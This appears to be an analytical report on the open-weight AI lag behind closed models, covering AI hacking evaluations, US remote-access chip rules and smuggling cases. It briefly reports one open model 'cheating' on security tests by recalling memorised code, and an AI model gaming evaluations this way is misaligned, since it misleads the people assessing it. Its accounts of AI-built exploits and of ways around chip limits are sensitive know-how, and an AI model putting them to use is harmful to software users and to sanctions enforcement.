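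On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the best score from a downloadable model was 93 days old. That is how far behind anyone relying on open weights was on that date, whereas the 64 days measure how long the capability took to reach the public. The 93-day figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

An average over many days therefore comes out longer than the lag at release. If every new open-weight leader arrives L days behind and the next one follows g days later,

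average lag = L + g/2

If each new leading open model trailed the best closed model by 64 days at release, and a new one came out every 60 days, the lag would average 94 days. Two careful testers could therefore correctly report lags of two months and three months for the same models, if one measured the lag at release and the other averaged it over time.

### The measurements

Epoch AI's general estimate averages the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model on their Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To allow for error, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leading model if it beat that model in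 at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

The average lag was four months, but the test was generous: an open-weight model can pass it while probably still being weaker than the closed one. When the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the average rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, shows the difference between the two tests. It scored 151.6, against 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, so on scores alone it was at least five months behind, but the margins of error on the two scores overlap heavily. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months.

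AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and in simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks. In a simulated company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

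Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on both general ability and hacking. In April, it had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind.

| Tester and date | What the tester compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
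| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
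| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

### Why the figures differ

Whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking or in general ability depends on the model. Epoch AI's two indexes suggest a larger lag in hacking, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better on general benchmarks than on exploits. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking and only one from December 2025 overall. Z.ai may have concentrated on the skills that hacking needs.

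A model's measured lag can depend as much on the test as on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's general suite. In AISI's simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the strongest closed model of its day. That result puts DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at or beyond the top of AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall in a network because it lacks persistence rather than hacking skill.

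Raschka's figure is among the lowest because he counts from a closed model's public release, uses plain scores, and happened to measure a month after a strong release. His record shows longer lags for earlier open releases, with DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024, so these figures give little support to the idea that the lag has been shrinking steadily.

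AISI's range narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's general average lag rose from three months to four. The two results cover different skills and periods, and so few leading models come out each year that one strong release can move an average by a month. A lag of roughly three to seven months fits most of the evidence, but claims that it is growing or shrinking are much less certain.

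### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 two tests. The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit at 16 stages, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice.

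According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 earned 32.2 per cent of the available credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24.4 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the point of running its own code.

The testers also placed Kimi K3 in a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

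Even one success in ten attempts is worrying, because an attacker can easily try again. But the test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route through it. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access. They did not test it against a well-defended company.

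The American models' scores also overstate what most people could get from them, because testers used the models with their outer safeguards switched off. When an ordinary Fable 5 customer asks for an exploit, an older model answers, whereas a Kimi K3 user has access to that model's full capability. For an attacker without approved access, the most useful model may therefore be an open-weight one that is several months behind.

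Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after the joint results came out. Anthropic then ran its own tests on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. By around the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model that did about as well on this test.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about open weights, but a result that puts a competitor level with its own restricted model does little to promote that model. Other tests of GLM-5.3 imply a longer lag. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran the model through 13 attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, from December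 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months.

A model months behind the best can still do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### What can bias the estimates

Testers can only compare models they know about and can use, and closed laboratories keep some of their best models private. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't offer the public a model of the same class until it released Fable 5 on 9 June. An index of publicly available models counts the lag from 9 June. If Mythos Preview could already have matched Amazon Ergo's score in April, Ergo's lag was about 63 days longer than the 175 days Raschka gives. Anthropic must also have had Mythos Preview working for some time before announcing it.

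Benchmark tuning biases the estimates in the same direction. Developers can train for the public tests that everybody uses, and Epoch AI finds that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, fixing bugs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private, rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

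GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. Tuning may not explain all of the difference between these gaps, because PortBench is harder and leaves more room for strong models to pull ahead. Still, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private test.

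Test scores can also overstate a model's skill if it remembers the code being tested. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that reviewers examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change, but this doesn't help it find flaws in a program it has never seen. Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it inflates scores for both open and closed models and may not change the lag much.

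The lag probably looks longer than it is, because AISI did not tune its test set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated what they could do. A determined user can spend weeks training and adjusting a downloaded model, which a tester with a deadline rarely does.

A lag in months also says little about the difference in ability unless the pace of progress is known. Roughly,

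gap in ability = progress per month × lag in months

If open models' lag falls from eight months to four while closed models improve twice as fast, the gap in ability stays the same. On Epoch AI's general index, the average gap was about 7 points in the October 2025 estimate and 8 in the May 2026 one. Dividing each gap by its lag gives a rate of progress of 2.3 and 2 points a month, so there is no sign in the index that faster progress made the gap in ability grow more than the lag in months suggests.

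Hacking ability has improved less evenly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent in CAISI's tests, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent in the joint test later in July. A small part of that difference may come from the set-up, since GLM-5.2 also scored about 3 points higher in the joint test. The lag in months is more useful to a defender who needs time to repair software, while the gap in scores is more useful for comparing two countries' abilities.

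### From a data centre to one graphics card

Most people who are allowed to download Kimi K3 can't run it, because it needs a rack of expensive chips. Someone with one gaming card has to wait for a small model to perform as well. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated this delay at 6 to 12 months, using the best model that would run on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a card that then cost less than $2,500.

The estimate counts from the closed model's release, so it includes the wait for any open-weight equivalent. If that wait averaged three months at the time, as Epoch AI estimated two months later, fitting the model on one card added another three to nine months. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in December 2024. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74 per cent in July 2025. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 16 gigabytes,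 half the memory of an RTX 5090.

A newer comparison gives a similar or slightly longer delay. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion weights, so a model of its size would also fit on the card at 4 bits. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index, above o1's 142.8 but below the 147.3 scored by OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. That puts it ten to fourteen months behind. This estimate is based on one model, whose score has a wide margin of error, and Epoch AI scored the version that Alibaba hosts. Epoch AI also cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in everyday use may be longer.

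Some capable models are too large for one gaming card but don't need a data centre. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, would take up about 160 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which would fit on two H200s. Anthropic gave the model public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

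People can use an open-weight model through a hosting company without owning a graphics card. The wait for a model small enough to run on their own hardware therefore matters most to those who want to avoid a host, such as a clinic with confidential records or a criminal who doesn't want anyone to see their requests.

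## Renting controlled chips through foreign data centres

A company that wants to run an open-weight model, or train a new one, can rent AI chips instead of buying them. Until November 2026, renting appeared to give Chinese companies a lawful way around the ban on sales.

In this arrangement, usually called remote access, the chips stay in the data centre, and the customer sends its own software and data over the internet and collects the results. Unlike users of a hosted model, the customer decides what runs on the chips. It can train a model, copy the weights home and end the contract. The owner of the chips can cut a customer off at any time, but a customer that has already finished training keeps the model.

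### Why BIS left renting alone

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the customer receives nothing that is controlled. BIS reaffirmed this advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A chip supplier therefore had to ask whether the data centre's operator was Chinese, but not whether the operator's customers were.

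In October 2023, BIS wrote that renting chips might give China the equivalent of the supercomputers it couldn't buy, and that the agency was still considering how to respond, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025). The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some of these rentals.

Public evidence on how much Chinese companies rent is patchy. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

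Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand also became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But import figures don't show how many of those chips were rented by Chinese customers, used by Western companies or smuggled on to China. AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) names one supplier, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers.

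### What suppliers and operators now have to do

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on who gets the computing power as well as where the chips go. For example, a manufacturer selling servers to a data centre in Ireland needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS decides applications case by case.

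In export law, being aware that a restricted use is highly probable counts as knowing about it, so the manufacturer can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the manufacturer to obtain evidence that the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the manufacturer knows of a restricted use unless the manufacturer resolves the doubt before going ahead.

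The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones, which Legal 500 describes as centres that use networks to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". So an operator can't stay under the limit by serving a large Chinese customer from two linked centres instead of one.

The requirement continues after delivery. If the Irish data centre signs up a large Chinese customer two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Ireland. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships chips without a licence has to warn the buyer of this requirement.

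Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS did not define the phrase, though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means more than 12 million TPP. BIS did not explain what happens to an operator that applies but has no licence by the deadline. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is future export restrictions, which would hurt an operator that needs new chips far more than one that doesn't.

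BIS exempted computing power used only to run a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products or content, for example in an online shop. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the exemption doesn't cover any system that generates text, images or software. The exemption might also be temporary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that, under the rule's preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

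Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, but if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the supplier files monthly reports instead. WilmerHale notes that the data-centre control has no such exemption. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to rent chips totalling more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

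### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832 TPP. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and the score comes out the same. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre can rent out 757 of these chips to restricted companies without a licence but not 758. National Law Review gives approximate scores for other chips:

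| Chip | TPP | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At 700 watts each, 758 H200s draw about half a megawatt, a tiny share of the gigawatts that Malaysia has been adding. They can still do a good deal of training:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

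Running at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations (758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000). That is enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights at 10^26 operations, about 43 times as many, which would take the same chips more than ten years.

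But 10^26 operations is a high bar. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with roughly a tenth as many. At the same rate, 758 H100s could repeat that run in a little over a year, or in about half the time if DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers throughout. A year is a long time in this field, and the final training run is usually a small part of a developer's computing. A laboratory with only one rental of this size would fall behind, but one that also had chips in China might not.

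The limit restricts distillation even less. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, the 23 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot would contain 46 billion tokens. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 on all of them once would take about 2.9 × 10^22 operations (6 × 104 billion weights used per token × 46 billion tokens). The 758 chips could do that in a little over a day.

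Memory matters as much as speed for serving a finished model, but TPP does not measure memory. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but much more memory, so a company that wants to stay below the limit would choose the H200. At sixteen chips per copy, 757 H200s can run 47 copies of Kimi K3. Each token takes about 208 billion operations, two for each weight in use. If the chips ran at a tenth of their top speed, they could produce about 360,000 tokens a second, or some 15 million answers of 2,000 tokens a day. That would be enough for a medium-sized business but not for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

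The limit hardly affects small users. Sixteen H200s, enough for a criminal gang or a university group to run one copy of Kimi K3, use about 2 per cent of it.

### Hard cases

A Chinese company could rent 500 H100s from each of three unrelated operators. Its total would be about twice the limit, but no single data centre would exceed the limit. The company could connect the three sites itself and spread one training run across them. BIS could argue that this links them, because the definition includes digital connections, but each operator may know nothing about the other two.

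In the opposite case, three Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which implies adding all three together. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group, which would leave each company below the limit. Adding them together is safer until BIS clarifies the point.

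The licence requirement is easier to apply to a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, since its ultimate parent is in China, than to a company with no parent whose Chinese founders have moved its headquarters to Singapore. In National Law Review's account, the requirement depends on headquarters, while the customer checks also cover ownership and control so that companies can't escape through restructurings and spin-offs. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats ownership and control as part of the licence requirement. The founders' move might therefore free the company from the requirement on National Law Review's reading, but it changes nothing on Jones Day's.

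The rules also cover indirect access, so renting through an intermediary doesn't legally avoid them, though it may help a renter evade them in practice. Some operators only provide the building and equipment for other companies' servers, and Royce Tan of MBSB Research said in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) that they may have little idea who finally uses the chips. Most operators have also promised their clients confidentiality. Since BIS counts missing information against the supplier, an honest operator that can't identify its tenants' customers could have trouble getting chips.

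According to A&O Shearman, the rule also covers customers who train or supply models for users in restricted countries. It would therefore apply if a Singapore company with no Chinese owners rented 2,000 H100s, trained a model and sent the weights to a firm in Shenzhen. That makes sense, because the Shenzhen firm would end up with the same file as if it had rented the chips itself. It is less clear whether a French company that hosts a model and answers prompts from China is supplying a model. If it is, the rule restricts some hosted access as well as rentals.

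National Law Review concludes that the control, as written, doesn't cover chips installed in US data centres, because those chips have never been exported. A Chinese company's supplier could therefore need a licence for chips in Dublin but not for the same chips in Virginia.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That is a good argument when a supplier is about to ship chips, because the shipment is an export and BIS already requires licences for some exports based on how the buyer will use the goods.

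The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. When an Irish operator rents a new customer chips it has owned for two years, no chip moves and the customer buys only a service. BIS can regulate that rental only by calling it a transfer. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 clearly allows every part of this approach. It also says BIS did not identify which prohibition the licences for existing rentals would lift.

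The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the matter by adding remote access to the 2018 act, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Two Republicans and two Democrats back a Senate version, but the bill has not become law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

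BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which makes it awkward for the agency to argue that it never needed one. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, wrote in *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act* that BIS was not authorised to require licences for remote access by foreigners. This is weaker evidence against BIS than it sounds, because the office was describing BIS's regulations at the time, which BIS has since changed. Whether the 2018 act allowed that change is a separate question.

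Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips for companies headquartered in China. BIS now reads this rule as covering chips in other countries if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, some suppliers have been breaking the law for up to three years, and BIS wants them to report themselves. The threshold appears to apply to data centres of any size, so one with 200 H100s could exceed it by renting 101 to a single Chinese customer.

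This is the least convincing part of the rule. BIS issued the 2023 requirement in the same month that it said it was still considering how to handle renting chips. If the requirement had already covered the main remote user of a data centre, BIS would have had much less to consider.

### Early responses

In early November, before the government acted, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their revenue had to come from outside China, as Udinmwen reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). That condition resembles BIS's 50 per cent test but is far looser than the new limit. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet it while renting about 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times what BIS now allows without a licence.

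By 5 December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and rent chips abroad to run them. The limit's design encourages this, because chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, while copies of a finished model can run separately in many small, unconnected data centres.

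NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had resisted further limits on foreign access until the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive days before the rule was announced. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, wrote on X that this controversy drove the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had used for years, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

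China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and objected to American interference in China's trade with other countries, Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. It had some leverage because the two countries' trade truce was due to expire in January and their presidents were about to meet in Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

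Malaysia, which has the most to lose in South-East Asia, chose to comply. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rules and said he would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had clarified the rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The government also plans to make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing, which gives Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate.

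Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the projects at risk are those that depend on Chinese demand. The damage to the economy as a whole looks small. The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

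## Getting the chips themselves: licensed sale, resale and smuggling

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can lose access to them as soon as the operator closes its account. Keeping chips in its own building in Shenzhen avoids that risk. Controlled chips reach Chinese companies, or their branches abroad, by four routes.

| Route | How the excluded buyer gets the chips | Position in December 2026 |
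|---|---|---|
| Licensed sale | BIS approves an export to a buyer in China | Possible for the H200 and weaker chips, but Nvidia has stopped shipping them |
| Overseas subsidiary | A Chinese company's foreign branch buys chips and uses them abroad | Lawful in many countries until November 2023. Now needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Resale | Somebody who bought the chips lawfully sells them on | Unlawful without a licence if the new buyer is in China or has its headquarters there |
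| Smuggling | The people arranging the purchase lie about the destination from the start | A crime |

A server can reach the same building through resale or smuggling. The two differ in what the first buyer intended, which matters to prosecutors because they have to prove what each person in the chain knew.

### A licence for the H200

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. It now decides case by case for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads its own memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, with 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919 TPP, is just under the TPP limit, and Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, is over it.

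The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount American customers have received.

On the day the policy took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips of this kind that are made abroad and shipped through the United States to foreign customers. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the two measures together carry out his December 2025 announcement, which promised to allow such sales in return for a quarter of the revenue.

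Baker McKenzie also describes a condition that covers models trained on the chips. If the Chinese buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a laboratory that rents licensed H200s from publishing its model. BIS would probably struggle to find out which chips had trained a published model, let alone get the model back.

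The easier policy applies only to buyers in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence if a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its data centre in Singapore. This is odd, because American officials can inspect a building in Singapore more easily than one in Shenzhen.

### How many H200s Nvidia sold

Nvidia sold few H200s to China in the first half of 2026, though it has not published the number. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, H200 sales to China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the volume insignificant in July. Nvidia blamed the low sales on opposition from Chinese regulators and took a $400 million charge for H200s it couldn't sell.

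Sales rose in the next quarter, when Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China from its Hopper series, which includes the H200, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That would buy about 75,000 H200s at $31,000 to $32,000 each, the quoted price for one version of the chip. The true number could be higher, since large customers rarely pay the quoted price, or lower, since Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the revenue also covers other Hopper products. A total in the tens of thousands is consistent with a Reuters report, published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, in which one source said several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

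The same report cites two people familiar with the matter who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. At the quoted price they would be worth nearly $19 billion, about eight times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have booked the sales yet, or the storage figure may be wrong, but nobody has publicly explained the difference.

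If the stockpile is real, Beijing has lately kept more H200s out of mainland China than Washington has. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as A&O Shearman notes, so moving the chips from Hong Kong to the mainland depends more on Beijing's permission than on Washington's. Chinese officials don't want their companies to depend on American chips, and reportedly prefer them to use Chinese ones for inference.

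On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. It can still sell weaker chips that need no licence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is almost fifteen times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales, although this counts orders, not deliveries.

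### Subsidiaries abroad

Before 17 November 2023, a Chinese company could get around the ban on exports to China by having a branch in, say, Malaysia buy the chips and use them there. From that date, BIS required a licence for exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going.

In January 2025, through the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS moved the existing requirement for the most advanced chips into the same part of the regulations as the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the new rule, and some exporters reasonably wondered whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that the doubt concerned Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia.

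The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It said the 2023 requirement had never lapsed, so any sale to a Chinese subsidiary during the year of confusion had needed a licence. But it also told genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, they didn't have to stop using chips they already had. A subsidiary that bought chips after misreading the law may therefore have kept them running.

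In November 2026 BIS read the requirement even more broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the agency now maintains that the requirement has always covered chips that a Chinese company pays for, directly or indirectly, even if someone else takes delivery.

### The main smuggling cases

Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist, told the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources told him that by early 2024 large operations were smuggling H100s, which have never been legal to sell in China. American prosecutors have since brought several cases, and Taiwan has brought one.

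| Case | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Two more men face charges |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to one buyer, at least $510 million of them diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
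| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers with B300 chips, 74 of which reached China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

The Department of Justice announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had admitted to a chip-smuggling scheme that ran from October 2024 to May 2025, in a case called Operation Gatekeeper. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to Hsu and the company, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. They allege that both men conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm (Arnold & Porter,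 2025).

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw and two other men. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports the allegation that the three sold servers through a company in South-East Asia, which repackaged them and sent them on to China. The South-East Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in total, and prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China. They have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia, and Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

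Willy Sun, a broker who worked with Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Steven Chang, who ran the Taiwan office, is still in Taiwan, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

The October case concerns Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he told manufacturers his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on to China. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes evidence that includes an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showing their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one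 of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. If convicted on every count, Lui could face more than 20 years in prison.

In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors call a senior Nvidia manager the central figure. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that this is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

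In the American cases, a company that looks like an ordinary customer places the order, the paperwork lists a destination that needs no licence, and the goods change hands again abroad. The manufacturer usually sees only the first step. Some of the front companies were unconvincing, though. In a Florida case, the supposed buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal.

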